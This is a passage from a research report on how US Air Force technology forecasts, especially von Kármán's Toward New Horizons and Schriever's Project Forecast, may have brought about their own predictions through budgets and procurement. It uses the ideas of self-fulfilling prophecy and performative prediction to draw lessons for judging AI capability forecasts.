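# How military technology forecasts shaped what got built, and what this implies for AI capability forecasts

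## What a technology forecast is, and how it can change its own outcome

A technology forecast is a statement about what machines will be able to do by some future date, or about when a particular machine will exist. Technology forecasting began in the late nineteenth century, mostly as entertainment. In an *Editorial* for a journal of technology assessment, Farooque describes how it drifted into warning, advocacy and propaganda once scientifically trained authors such as H. G. Wells took it up. After the Second World War, it became a job for professional staff. According to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US Air Force, was created in the late 1940s partly to help with technology forecasting. The Air Force and other American defence bodies also commissioned large studies, and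 many of the aircraft, engines and missiles in those studies later flew.

In 1963 and 1964, the Air Force command that bought new aircraft ran a study, Project Forecast, which predicted a giant transport aircraft. The command then bought one, the C-5. It is hard to know how much credit the forecasters deserve, because the forecast may have led to the purchase. If they foresaw an aircraft that would have been built anyway, their methods are worth copying. But if the forecast came true because the command acted on it, the success owes more to the Air Force's budget than to foresight, and a forecaster without a budget should not expect to repeat it.

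The same doubt applies to AI capability forecasts, which are dated or quantified statements of what AI systems will be able to do. Some of the companies that publish these forecasts also raise and spend the money to build the systems.

### Where a forecast could enter

Procurement is the process by which a government specifies, funds and buys equipment. In the US Air Force of the 1950s and 1960s, it went roughly as follows. A laboratory, a manufacturer or one of the flying commands proposed an idea, and planners paid for preliminary studies. If headquarters liked the results, it issued a requirement, a formal statement of what the new system must do, such as its range and payload, and by when. The service could then use the requirement to justify a request for money. The project also needed a line in the budget, which the Secretary of Defense or Congress could cut in any year. Once the project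 had funds, the Air Force invited manufacturers to compete, signed a contract and tested the result. The process ended at initial operational capability, the date at which a system is first ready for use by a military unit.

Military systems took many years to develop and field. The *1960 Aerospace Forecast of Technical Requirements* (1960), from the Aerospace Industries Association, the American aircraft and missile makers' trade body, charts a system's life from the definition of a concept to phase-out on a time axis that runs to sixteen years. Major Ben Swett of the Air Force noted in *Fundamental Theory and Problems Related to Long Range Forecasting* (1968) that people deciding on basic research needed to know about threats up to twenty years ahead, because so much time passed between a first decision and a system in the field. Swett also argued that every plan contains a forecast, so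 a planner can only choose whether to write it down where others can criticise it.

A written forecast could influence this process at almost any point. It could introduce an idea to the people who commissioned preliminary studies. If respected engineers wrote that an engine of a certain thrust would be available by 1968, the officer drafting a requirement could ask for an aircraft that needed that thrust. The service could show the forecast to Congress. Manufacturers read it too, and could spend their own research money to be ready to bid. If the engine then arrived in 1968, that was partly because the forecast had led to a contract that required it.

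It also matters which event the forecaster had in mind. Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, reproduces a seven-level scale of what a forecast may concern: new scientific understanding, a laboratory demonstration, a full-scale prototype, first operational use, wide adoption, the social consequences of adoption, or future conditions that will call for some new capability. Physicists may reach the first two levels on a modest budget and for reasons of their own. First operational use requires a customer, and there was only one customer for a heavy bomber in the United States.

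### Saying what will happen and saying what someone wants

Hetman credits the standard distinction between exploratory and normative forecasts to Erich Jantsch's study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (Jantsch (1967), in *Technological forecasting in perspective*). An exploratory forecast describes what is likely to happen if present trends and plans continue. For example, a forecaster might plot the thrust of jet engines by year and extend the line. A normative forecast starts from a goal and works back to the technology needed to reach it. A planner who wants to land a division overseas within a few days might first derive the size of the aircraft, then the size of its engines.

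The difference is clear in theory but was not in practice, and people at the time knew it. A 1966 journal article, also titled *Technological Forecasting in Perspective*, opens with the complaint that hardly anyone agreed on what the term meant. Two years after Jantsch's split appeared, Roberts (1969) at MIT was already criticizing it in *Exploratory and normative technological forecasting: a critical appraisal*. The confusion also extended beyond weapons. Ronca describes a 1964 motion in the Swiss parliament that asked for studies of the country's development but left it unclear whether the experts should forecast the future or propose goals for it.

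The Aerospace Industries Association's *1959 Annual Forecast of Trends and Requirements*, the sixth in a yearly series, mixes the two kinds of forecast. Member companies supplied the information, and the association sent the result to the Department of Defense, other government agencies and the industry's suppliers. Some of it is exploratory, such as the prediction that the speed of sustained flight in the atmosphere would probably level off at about Mach 4 within ten years. (The fastest aircraft in service in 1970, the SR-71, cruised a little above Mach 3.) Other passages are in effect normative, such as the statements that reliable gas-lubricated bearings for gyroscopes "must be perfected by 1965" and that by 1970 the industry would need two or three times as many specialists in human factors, the study of how people cope with machines and extreme environments. A prediction like the last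 one is also a hiring plan and a funding request from the companies that would do the hiring and receive the funds.

The association was open about this. It offered the 1959 edition "to encourage the direction of research and development studies" towards ends that would serve the industry, the defence effort and the public. The foreword to the 1960 edition gives the purpose as timely advice and adds that "its hope is to foster the research and development required". It would be unfair to read the series as pure salesmanship, because the association also told readers of the 1960 edition to expect a considerable fall in production volume for most systems. The hope stated in the foreword is not evidence that the Pentagon changed its spending.

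### Prophecies that act on events

The sociologist Robert Merton named the general phenomenon in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". He started from a line by another sociologist, W. I. Thomas, which *Foresight in Organizations* quotes as "If men define things as real, they are real in their consequences." In Merton's best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. In his strict sense, the prophecy must be false at the start and become true because of the behaviour it sets off. The prophet can then cite the failure as proof of having been right all along. Merton also noted the reverse case, in which a prophecy prompts people to prevent what it predicts.

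Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who has studied both missile guidance and financial markets, extended the idea from rumours to expert knowledge. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) follows the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing stock options. When the Chicago options exchange opened in 1973, the formula fitted prices rather poorly. The fit improved after traders began carrying sheets of its output onto the floor and buying options that looked cheap by comparison. It worsened again after the 1987 crash, and MacKenzie argues that trading strategies built on the same theory contributed to the crash. MacKenzie calls this kind of influence performativity and distinguishes three grades of it: practitioners may merely use a theory, their use may affect what happens, or that effect may bring the world closer to the theory. Even a study that every general has read may have been used without affecting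 what happened.

Following this usage, this report calls a forecast performative if it changes the outcome it describes, in either direction. A self-fulfilling forecast makes its own outcome more likely or earlier. A self-defeating forecast, often a warning, makes its own outcome less likely or later. These definitions are based on a forecast's effect, but those in the military literature of the 1960s were not always. Swett defined both kinds by intention, as forecasts "designed" to bring about or prevent their own conclusions, and classed them with salesmanship. Rochberg (1967), in the RAND paper *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, required neither an intention nor an effect. He counted a prediction as self-affecting if it was about the future, it was public in the sense that people who could influence the result knew of it, and there was a plausible chain of causes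 by which they might do so.

Rochberg's "might" matters because a plausible way for a forecast to affect its outcome often has little effect. The best-studied case in 1967 was election polling, where many people suspected a bandwagon effect. Rochberg cites a review of the polling research that found no evidence of a large net effect on results, though small effects remained possible. So the fact that an institution could have fulfilled its own forecast is a reason to look for evidence that it did, but is not itself evidence.

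### The formal version

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) expresses the idea mathematically for machine learning. In its opening example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary statistics a forecaster chooses a model, with settings θ, to fit outcomes drawn from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ): the outcomes come from a distribution that depends on which model the forecaster has put to use. The quantity to minimise is then the "performative risk",

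PR(θ) = the expected loss of model θ on outcomes drawn from D(θ),

where the loss is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between forecast and event. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the very outcomes it brings about. Put less formally, a forecaster publishes, watches how people react, looks at the result, and finds no reason to change the forecast.

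Whether such a point exists, and whether forecasters would reach it by repeated revision, depends mostly on how strongly outcomes respond to the forecast. Let ε be the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift when the forecast shifts by one unit. Let β be the limit on how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and let γ measure how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is smaller than γ/β, repeated revision converges to a single stable point at a steady rate. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, which means that outcomes must shift less than the forecast does. Dropping any one of the assumptions allows cases where revision never settles.

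In one of their examples, the event fails to happen whenever the forecast puts its chance at a half or more, and happens whenever the forecast is lower. No forecast is stable, and revising it flips it between 1 and 0 forever. Social scientists had met this worry earlier, as the claim that people's reactions must falsify any public prediction. Rochberg quotes the conclusion of a proof against that claim. If a correct private prediction is possible, a correct public one is too, provided the quantities involved are bounded and people's reactions vary continuously with what they hear. The proof doesn't cover the example above because the reaction there jumps when the forecast reaches a half.

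Stability does not make a forecast good, though. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which repeated revision converges on the forecast with the highest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues have a less extreme example, a biased coin whose bias responds to the forecast. Suppose the coin would come up heads 70% of the time without a forecast, and each point that a forecaster adds to the announced chance above 50% adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. The stable forecast is 75%, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. But a forecaster who wants the smallest expected squared error should announce 83%, even though heads then comes up only about 77% of the time. A forecaster judged only on accuracy can therefore gain slightly by exaggerating, because this makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

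### A worked illustration

The weapons case needs less machinery. The numbers here are invented, to show the logic. Suppose that without any forecast a new engine would enter service in 15 years. Someone publishes a forecast of f years, funders respond, and the arrival date moves to

15 − k(15 − f),

where k measures how strongly they respond. With k = 0 nobody reacts and the engine comes in year 15 whatever the forecast was.

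Suppose the forecast is 5 years and k is 0.8. The engine then arrives in year 15 − 0.8 × 10 = 7. A historian who compares the forecast with the actual date finds an error of only two years. But if nobody had made the forecast or acted on it, the engine would have arrived in year 15, and the forecast was ten years off from that counterfactual date. If k is 1, the funders pay whatever it takes to meet the published date, and any forecast comes true, whether it is 5 years or 14.

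When k is below zero, the forecast is self-defeating. Suppose the engine is for an enemy missile, and the 5-year forecast frightens governments into a treaty that slows the missile's development, with k = −0.5. The missile arrives in year 20, and the warning looks 15 years wrong. Swett used the example of demographers who predicted famine from population growth. By his account, Japan took the warning seriously and changed its behaviour, so it would be "the height of ingratitude" to criticise the demographers for inaccuracy.

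This toy model's stable point, in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, is 15 years, the one forecast that doesn't change the arrival date. With squared error, their condition for repeated revisions to settle there is that k lies between −1 and 1. If the forecasters see the new schedule of 7 years and honestly publish it, urgency falls and arrival slips to 8.6 years, then to 9.9 after the next revision, and so on back towards 15. An ambitious date therefore speeds up the work only while forecasters leave it unrevised. With k = −1, the forecasts swing between 5 and 25 indefinitely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a machine-learning remedy for such swings, a penalty that slows each revision and prevents large jumps.

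The formula is too simple to rely on heavily. Real planners revise a few times at most, and they can't recover money already spent. The formula also has no minimum development time, so a large enough k gives an engine next year. But if no team can build an engine in under eight years, no budget will make a five-year forecast come true. Rochberg's sketch of how famine warnings might spur food technology is more realistic on this point, since every improvement arrives a fixed number of years after the warning that prompted it.

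The illustration shows why we cannot infer k from a good score. Let B be the counterfactual date, which was 15 there. A historian can observe the error, (B − f)(1 − k), but not B or k. Each row below describes a different history in which the forecast was year 5 and the engine came in year 7.

| Arrival without the forecast (B) | Response of funders (k) | Actual arrival | Visible error | Years the forecast saved |
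|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 7 | 0 | Year 7 | 2 years | 0 |
| Year 9 | 0.5 | Year 7 | 2 years | 2 |
| Year 15 | 0.8 | Year 7 | 2 years | 8 |
| Year 25 | 0.9 | Year 7 | 2 years | 18 |

The top row is plain foresight and the bottom row is nearly all steering. Collecting more forecasts does not by itself distinguish the two. Every system would arrive on its forecast date if forecasters foresaw perfectly or if funders followed the forecasts perfectly, so a chart of predicted against actual years would show the same straight line in both cases.

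People who run prediction software can tackle this problem directly because they have a steady stream of predictions and outcomes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) belongs to a literature on detecting such feedback in that kind of data. A defence planner, by contrast, had only one forecast of one aircraft. Swett also pointed out that the evidence that would verify a long-range forecast tends to appear at the same time as the condition the forecast was supposed to help planners obtain or avoid.

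### Four tests

That leaves historical evidence about B and k. Four questions get at one or the other, and none of them is conclusive alone.

**Was the work already under way?** If a manufacturer was already running the engine on a test stand when the forecasters visited, the engine would have arrived at about the same time without the forecast. Rochberg gives the example of a basketball coach who predicts a win by 15 points. The players know the bookmakers favour them by 8 and discount the coach's figure for optimism, so their expectations barely change. A forecast that repeats what the relevant people already expect should have little effect on them. This test can mislead, because a project under way can still be cancelled, and the forecast may have prevented that. The earlier work may also have started because of an earlier forecast.

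**Can anyone trace a decision to the forecast?** This question is about k. The best evidence would be a requirement, budget line or contract that takes its figures from the study, or a record of officials changing their minds after reading it. Dates also help, since a decision made before the study cannot have resulted from it. But officials also cite studies to justify what they had already decided, so a cited study may not have affected the decision. Some influence also leaves no written record, as when a member of the study panel goes on to run the programme.

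**Did unfunded predictions fare worse?** Large studies contained many predictions by the same authors, and funders backed only some of them. If the unfunded predictions came true about as often as the funded ones, the authors had some foresight. If only the funded ones came true, money looks like the cause. But funders try to back the most promising predictions, so the unfunded ones may have been less likely to come true anyway. The comparison is most informative when money was withheld for reasons unrelated to engineering, such as a general budget cut or a quarrel between services.

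**Did others who did not act on the forecast reach the same result?** A foreign air force or a civilian industry that reached it at about the same time, without the study, gives a rough estimate of B. The jet engine shows how widely an expectation can be shared. In *Technology and the Air Force* (1997), edited by Neufeld, Watson and Chenoweth, James Young describes how Frank Whittle, a 21-year-old British flight cadet, concluded in 1928 that propellers and piston engines would never reach the speeds and heights he had in mind. By 1935, aerodynamicists at a congress in Italy clearly understood that propellers and piston engines could not take an aircraft past the speed of sound. An official report issued that year forecasting jets could have been entirely correct and made no difference. The test is weaker when the two efforts were not independent. Cold War rivals watched each other closely,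 so a Soviet bomber that appeared soon after an American one may have been a response to it.

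## Toward New Horizons (1945): a forecast that argued for laboratories and budgets

The earliest of the large American studies was *Toward New Horizons*, which a group of scientists wrote in 1945 for the Army Air Forces, the branch that became the US Air Force two years later. Its commander, General Henry Arnold, expected to win the war and then lose most of his scientists to their universities. *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn 1988), a study from the Air Force's history office, describes how Arnold raised the problem with Theodore von Kármán in September 1944, in a car parked by a runway at La Guardia airport in New York. *Architects of American Air Supremacy* (Daso 1997) dates the talk to August. Von Kármán was a Hungarian-born engineer who ran the aeronautics laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Arnold told him to forget the current war and report on air power "in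 five years, or ten, or sixty-five".

Arnold's request already contained part of the answer, because it told the scientists to consider supersonic aircraft, aircraft without crews, deadlier bombs, defences against future aircraft, communications, weather and atomic energy. He followed up with a memorandum on 7 November, reprinted with the two main reports in *Prophecy Fulfilled* (Gorn, 1994). In it he asked for research programmes that could guide the service for ten to twenty years and serve as "a basis for adequate Congressional appropriations". He feared that large stocks of obsolete equipment would give Congress a false sense of security, and he asked what proportion of the available money should go to research. He therefore wanted the same people to make the forecast and the argument for funds.

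Von Kármán recruited about three dozen scientists and engineers, mostly from Caltech and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and called them the Scientific Advisory Group. His deputy was Hugh Dryden, an aerodynamicist from the National Bureau of Standards. Some officers objected to taking people from industry, but Arnold let him do it, and the recruits included George Schairer of Boeing.

In late April 1945 von Kármán and a small party flew to Europe. American soldiers had just found a secret research institute in a forest near Braunschweig, with 56 buildings disguised as farmhouses. The party questioned the institute's scientists, and the Army microfilmed about three million documents. Near Munich, Dryden and a colleague interviewed Wernher von Braun and other engineers behind the V-2, the rocket Germany began firing at Allied cities in September 1944. Von Kármán met Arnold in Paris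 in July and delivered an interim report, *Where We Stand*, on 22 August.

Von Kármán thought the Germans led in high-speed flight because they had received money for large supersonic wind tunnels years before anyone planned such tunnels in the United States, not because they were better scientists. Until shortly before he wrote, the Americans had only one small supersonic tunnel, with a cross-section 7.5 inches square. He similarly credited the success of the V-2 to an early start, military support and boldness more than to striking new science. His predictions should be read with this in mind, since he believed that funding largely determined when a technology arrived.

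### The eight "fundamental realities"

*Where We Stand* lists eight "fundamental realities" of future air war. It gives no dates for them, so none can be judged late, and a few use words such as "perfect" that set a standard no real system could meet.

The first prediction was that aircraft, with or without pilots, would fly far faster than sound. The V-2 already did. For piloted aircraft the main obstacle was drag, which rises steeply near the speed of sound. Swept-back wings delay that rise because the air meets them at an angle and behaves as if it were moving more slowly. Adolf Busemann had proposed such wings in 1935, and German researchers had developed them from 1942. In April 1945, before he left for Europe, von Kármán had also arranged tests of a swept wing at 1.72 times the speed of sound in an Army wind tunnel. The Bell X-1, a straight-winged research aircraft he had analysed for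 Arnold during the war, passed the speed of sound in October 1947. American fighters that could do so in level flight entered service in 1954.

Second, unmanned weapons would carry destruction several thousand miles. Von Kármán put the V-2's range at about 250 miles, but von Braun's team had drawings and calculations for a two-stage version meant to reach about 3,000. The Soviet Union fired a rocket over intercontinental range in August 1957. Von Kármán's group was right about the distance, but it expected two types of long-range pilotless bomber, both with wings, and the United States and the Soviet Union came to rely on wingless ballistic missiles.

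The third reality was that small amounts of explosive would destroy several square miles. This was hardly a forecast, because the Hiroshima bomb had done it sixteen days earlier.

The fourth prediction was that target-seeking missiles would perfect the defence against "present-day aircraft". Germany had some 25 projects for homing devices in August 1944 but never used a homing anti-aircraft missile in combat. The US Air Force and Navy fielded homing missiles in the mid-1950s. A bomber of 1945 would have stood little chance against the defences of 1960, so the prediction was reasonably accurate, apart from the claim that the defence would be perfected.

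The fifth was that only very fast aircraft or missiles would get through such defences, and it is the most clearly wrong of the eight. In December 1972 the United States flew more than 700 sorties over North Vietnam with subsonic B-52s and lost 15 bombers to missiles. The losses were serious, but radar jamming helped most of the bombers get through. Later American designers made aircraft hard for radar to detect. The B-2 is subsonic and has no tail, a layout that von Kármán recommended in the same report because he expected it to give longer range.

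The sixth and seventh predictions owed little to Germany. Von Kármán predicted perfect communication between fighter commanders and every aircraft, and he expected crews to find targets, navigate and land in any weather and in darkness. He judged that German radar in 1945 was about where American and British radar had been in early 1942, and American ground controllers were already directing aircraft by radar in Europe. By the late 1950s, computers on the ground could send steering instructions to interceptors by radio. Weather became less of an obstacle only gradually, and in 1999 cloud over Kosovo still prevented many attacks with laser-guided bombs. Daso considers the passage on radar the most far-sighted in the report, because American bombing doctrine in Europe still depended mainly on crews seeing their targets.

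Last, *Toward New Horizons* forecast that fully equipped airborne forces would strike distant points and be supplied by air. Allied paratroop divisions had already landed in Normandy and the Netherlands in 1944, and aircraft carried food to West Berlin in 1948 and 1949. Moving an army's full equipment by air proved harder. When the United States sent an army to Saudi Arabia in 1990, the soldiers flew but most of their tanks went by ship.

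### Five per cent of a war

Von Kármán wrote the final report in a hurry, hoping to publish in time to weaken a War Department plan to put all long-range defence research under central civilian control. Arnold had a heart attack in the autumn and asked for an earlier date. Von Kármán delivered the first volume, *Science, the Key to Air Supremacy*, on 15 December 1945. Twelve more volumes contained 32 monographs by specialists.

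By now the predictions of August had become aims, with much the same contents. In his covering letter, von Kármán called for ten years of vigorous development and listed "principal goals", among them supersonic flight, pilotless aircraft, all-weather flying, perfected communication and the movement of entire armies by air. In the last chapter, on organisation, he wanted large development centres, research managers separate from the officials who bought aircraft, a permanent scientific advisory group, and science degrees for far more officers.

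Von Kármán answered Arnold's question about money with some reluctance. He reasoned that because large industrial companies spent about 5% of a year's business on research, and the business of an air force is war, peacetime research should get 5% of what a year of war had cost. (In both books, Gorn gives the companies' 5% as a share of profits, which would make the sum much smaller, but the letter has "the total sum involved in their year's business".) If a war year cost $100, research would get $5 every year. Von Kármán supposed that the whole peacetime budget would be 15% to 20% of wartime spending, or $15 to $20, so research would take between a quarter and a third of it.

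The comparison with industry is weaker than it looks. A company that spends 5% of its turnover on research will probably spend less when turnover collapses, but von Kármán set the research budget at 5% of spending in a year of total war and kept it there while everything else shrank by 80% or more. He also argued that atomic weapons made a powerful air force more necessary than before, and that 5% was a modest price for avoiding a war or being ready for one. A reader who accepted the forecast of sudden attack by fast, unmanned, atomic weapons had a good reason to accept the budget.

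Von Kármán also stood to gain from some of the spending he recommended. In 1942 he and several colleagues founded Aerojet to make the small rocket motors that his Caltech group had developed to help aircraft take off. When he joined Arnold in 1944, the general's lawyers had him give up his consulting work and any part in the company's negotiations, but Daso found that he kept his shares. Aerojet held more than $5.2 million in military contracts by then, and an investment of about $1,500 eventually brought von Kármán a small fortune. *Where We Stand* named rocket research among the most important responsibilities of the Air Forces and urged them to exploit long-burning solid-fuel motors, one of his group's specialities. Daso thinks it would be hard to prove that von Kármán deliberately steered work to Aerojet. The conflict of interest does not discredit the prediction, since rockets proved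 as important as he claimed, but it makes the report less disinterested than Arnold's idea of outside scientific advice suggests.

### What followed

Arnold and other senior officers praised the report, but few people could read it at first. The Air Forces restricted it to headquarters staff and the leaders of the command that developed and bought equipment, and did not declassify the whole set until 1960. Congress did not follow the 5% rule. For 1947 the service asked for $186 million for research and received $111 million, a cut of 40%, and Congress remained frugal for the rest of the decade. Gorn records that the cut ended most of the detailed plans for carrying out the report.

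In October 1945 the Air Forces invited companies to propose guided missiles with ranges of up to 5,000 miles, and in 1946 Consolidated-Vultee won a contract, MX-774, to study the guidance, control and lightweight structure of an intercontinental rocket. Gorn attributes the decision "at least partly" to von Kármán's group, since planners had sided with it against Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, who thought such missiles futuristic. But in July 1947 the Air Forces, short of money, cancelled MX-774 and kept their winged missiles, which looked closer to being usable. The company spent the remaining funds on three test rockets. All three failed in flight in 1948, but the designers of the Atlas missile later built on their swivelling engines and pressurised tanks.

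Von Kármán's group was more successful in getting wind tunnels built. Frank Wattendorf, his former student and close aide, proposed a new development centre to an Air Forces general in June 1945, soon after the tour of the German laboratories. Stuart Symington, the first Secretary of the Air Force, eventually persuaded Congress to provide $100 million, and the service built the Arnold Engineering Development Center at Tullahoma, Tennessee. It opened in 1951 and tested aircraft, engines and missiles for decades.

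The advisory group nearly disappeared. On 20 December 1945 von Kármán asked Arnold to make it permanent, and Arnold agreed but retired in February 1946 before acting. His successor, General Carl Spaatz, set up the Scientific Advisory Board, which first met that June. It reported to the director of research, Curtis LeMay, although von Kármán had wanted it to report to Spaatz. In October 1947 the leaders of the new Air Force considered abolishing the board, and it no longer appeared on the organisation charts. While von Kármán was on holiday in Paris, his secretary had to stop the guided missile division from taking over his office and her desk. The board did not gain direct access to the chief of staff until the spring of 1948.

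A separate research command took longer still. Donald Putt, who had studied under von Kármán, became the Air Force's director of research in 1948. He and a circle of younger officers arranged for the chief of staff to address the board in April 1949. Theodore Walkowicz, an officer who had worked on *Toward New Horizons* and suggested its title, wrote the speech, which ended by asking the board to study how the Air Force organised its research. The resulting report, by a group under the physicist Louis Ridenour, recommended a separate command. Nearly all the top headquarters staff opposed it in January 1950, but the vice chief of staff announced the change the next day.

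### Foresight, steering and luck

Gorn writes that von Kármán "fixed the agenda of research and development for decades to come". He also writes that, by the summer of 1946, the service had carried out only the wind-tunnel project from *Toward New Horizons*. Both statements can be true if "agenda" means a list of subjects that officers thought worth pursuing when they had money. But shaping such a list is a very different kind of influence from getting projects carried out, and it leaves few traces in the records.

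Hindsight also makes the list look more specific than it was. Gorn's *Prophecy Fulfilled* illustrates the forecasts with photographs of later weapons, including the B-52 and two pilotless bombers, Matador and Snark. Von Kármán's group wrote in 1945 that it did not expect bombers to keep growing, but the B-52 weighed more than three times as much as the B-29, the main American heavy bomber at the end of the war. Matador and Snark flew slower than sound. The group had mentioned such aircraft as a possible intermediate step towards a pilotless bomber that flew at twice the speed of sound.

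Daso also thinks highly of the reports, calling them the blueprint for building the Air Force over the next two decades, but he warns in his preface that air power often advanced through "dumb luck and happenstance" rather than superior planning. He is describing the whole period, but luck also played a part in the forecast. Von Kármán was waiting in Paris for orders when the message about Braunschweig arrived, and one member of the mission recalled that looting and the approach of the Russians made timing critical.

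German or Allied engineers had already built, tested or at least drawn something close to nearly every item on the list of eight. Von Kármán's choices are still a reason to trust his judgement, since he had to decide which of hundreds of German projects mattered, but much of the list would probably have come true without him. The institutions he argued for were the exception. The Air Forces had no large centre for supersonic testing or permanent board of outside scientists, and in 1947 the leadership was close to giving up the board it had.

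The documents support this too. Von Kármán's memorandum of December 1945 led to the board through a series of letters and meetings with named generals, and his associates pressed for the Tullahoma centre and the research command until they got them. The connection to weapons is looser. The invitation that led to MX-774 came after *Where We Stand* but before the final report, and Arnold had been asking about pilotless aircraft since 1944. The clearest case of the German trip changing an aircraft is Boeing's new jet bomber, the B-47, and the forecast played no part in it. Schairer wrote to Boeing from Germany in May 1945 about the swept-wing data, and the company redesigned the bomber with swept wings. It began this work before von Kármán had finished even the interim report.

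The 1947 budget cut allows a rough comparison between funded and unfunded predictions. Research aircraft kept their money, and the X-1 broke the sound barrier that year. The long-range rocket lost its money and was delayed until the 1950s. But Congress cut only the total, and the Air Forces chose which projects to drop, partly on their technical prospects. There was also no hydrogen bomb light enough for a rocket to carry in 1947, so more money might not have produced a useful weapon much sooner. Money was not always enough, either. The Air Force later spent heavily on the nuclear-powered aircraft that von Kármán had urged it to investigate, and never flew one. The missiles that survived the cut had wings, as in his forecast. If the forecast affected that choice at all, it may have steered money away from the rocket, which eventually proved the better design.

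Soviet engineers reached several of the same results at about the same time without the American report. The MiG-15, a swept-wing jet fighter, first flew in December 1947, less than three months after its American counterpart, the F-86, and the Soviet intercontinental rocket of 1957 flew its full range more than a year before Atlas did. This suggests that swept-wing fighters and long-range rockets would not have arrived much later without the report. But the two countries were not independent cases, because the Red Army had also captured German engineers, documents and rocket parts. The comparison therefore mostly shows how much both sides could have learned from the same German laboratories without a forecast.

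## Project Forecast (1963–64): a forecast written by the command that bought the aircraft

Von Kármán had wanted the officers who managed research to be independent of those who bought aircraft, and in 1950 the Air Force gave research a command of its own. In April 1961 it reversed that decision and made a single organisation, Air Force Systems Command, responsible for taking a weapon from first idea to full production. Its head, General Bernard Schriever, had run the programme for the first American intercontinental missiles and had learned from von Kármán's advisory board what scientists could do for him. Two years later the Secretary of the Air Force, Eugene Zuckert, asked him to forecast the technology of the coming decade. The command that produced Project Forecast could therefore start developing the weapons it predicted as soon as it had the money.

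### "Back into the airplane business"

Gorn traces the study to Zuckert's feeling that an "intellectual staleness" had overcome the Air Force. Zuckert thought of asking Schriever. He did not want to involve the staff of Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, because he feared they would turn the study into a long department-wide analysis. On 9 March 1963 General Curtis LeMay, the chief of staff, told Schriever to study how the pace of technological change would affect Air Force planning for 1965 to 1975.

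Colonel Ray Soper, the study's deputy for programming, said more bluntly in 1966 that its purpose was "to get the Air Force back into the airplane business" after a decade of preoccupation with missiles. Zuckert dismissed that motive. Both men may have been right, since Zuckert commissioned the study but left its direction entirely to Schriever.

The future of crewed aircraft was in dispute, and many of McNamara's officials thought ballistic missiles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon had cancelled the F-108, a fast interceptor, and some officials wanted to cancel the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. In the autumn of 1963, before the report existed, Schriever and his project manager, Major General Charles Terhune, released some early findings to the press to win public support. Schriever told audiences that aerospace science had not reached a plateau, and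 cited a panel that had identified more than forty possible new systems.

The final recommendations fit Soper's account. A summary dated 12 February 1964 is in *MIT* (1963), a folder at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library from the papers of H. Guyford Stever, who then chaired the Scientific Advisory Board. Schriever's staff recommended technical preparation for five weapon systems, all of them aircraft or weapons for aircraft: a bomber, an air-launched missile, a giant cargo aircraft, a small vertical-takeoff transport, and a vertical-takeoff attack aircraft. Intercontinental missiles appeared only in a supplementary list of technologies that deserved more emphasis. The motive remains unclear, because Schriever was the service's leading missile officer and the missile force was already well funded by 1963.

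### Five hundred people and a filter

Between 400 and 500 people worked on the study at some point. They came from 70 corporations, 26 colleges and universities, and dozens of military and government bodies. Most of the work took place in June and July 1963 in Inglewood, California, close to Caltech and the big aerospace companies. One participant recalled that the project was so big that "you just couldn't see how anybody could get their arms around it".

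The panels narrowed the options in stages. Twelve technology panels, on subjects from propulsion to data processing, listed what they thought science would allow. They used four criteria: direct usefulness to national security, a high chance of practical success, a major advance over systems already planned, and reasonable cost. A threat panel compared each candidate with the weapons that hostile powers had or might build, and a policy panel sorted the candidates according to American foreign policy. Five capability panels, on subjects such as limited war and continental defence, turned the remaining candidates into weapons and support systems. A cost panel priced these systems, and a final panel chose among them by cost-effectiveness.

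These filters affect how much credit the forecasters deserve. A "high chance of practical success" favours things that engineers already have partly working, so the list should have turned out fairly accurate even if nobody had acted on it. The policy panel made it more likely that someone would act. With help from Defense and State Department officials, it drew up military goals close to McNamara's doctrine of flexible response, which called for forces that could fight limited wars without starting an all-out nuclear exchange. The technology panels made exploratory forecasts, and the other panels kept the ones that served a normative forecast.

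Some of the advisers were unhappy. In April 1963 the advisory board's secretary reported to Stever that General Nathan Twining, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the project to act as "a moratorium on other important things" until it finished. If Twining was right, the forecast delayed some work before it sped up any. The secretary also warned Stever to watch for statements that the board had approved the results.

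### The budget of November 1963

Schriever briefed Zuckert and LeMay on 3 September 1963, McNamara's deputy and research director on 23 September, and McNamara himself on 24 October. According to Gorn, they all liked what they heard. McNamara invited Schriever to propose changes to the research budget for fiscal year 1965, and delayed printing the budget until late November to give him time. Schriever's amendments reached McNamara on 22 November, the day President Kennedy was assassinated. Government business stopped, and the amendments never entered the budget.

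Because of the accident, none of the proposals received this money. The giant transport went ahead anyway, so it did not depend on those amendments. The episode also shows how early a forecast can influence spending. Briefings had persuaded McNamara to offer budget changes nearly five months before Schriever sent out the report on 12 March 1964.

Schriever could also act on the results through his own headquarters. That November he told his field commanders that Zuckert and LeMay wanted the panels' reports to serve as "blueprints", not orders, and that everything would go through established channels, many of which ran through that headquarters. A special staff of twenty, working in a hangar at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, wrote the final report, fed its conclusions into the command's programming and budgeting, and then monitored whether the command was following them.

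### The C-5A: a date nearly three years early

The most important recommendation was the transport, which the panels called the CX-X. It was to carry troops, tanks and helicopters to a war zone without stopping at intermediate bases. Schriever's aircraft division began studying its airframe and engines in March 1964, the month the report came out. Schriever moved the aircraft's planned initial operational capability forward from late 1971 to early 1969, before anyone had built or tested the engines. About six months later, the Air Force approved the purchase of three squadrons. The aircraft became the Lockheed C-5A.

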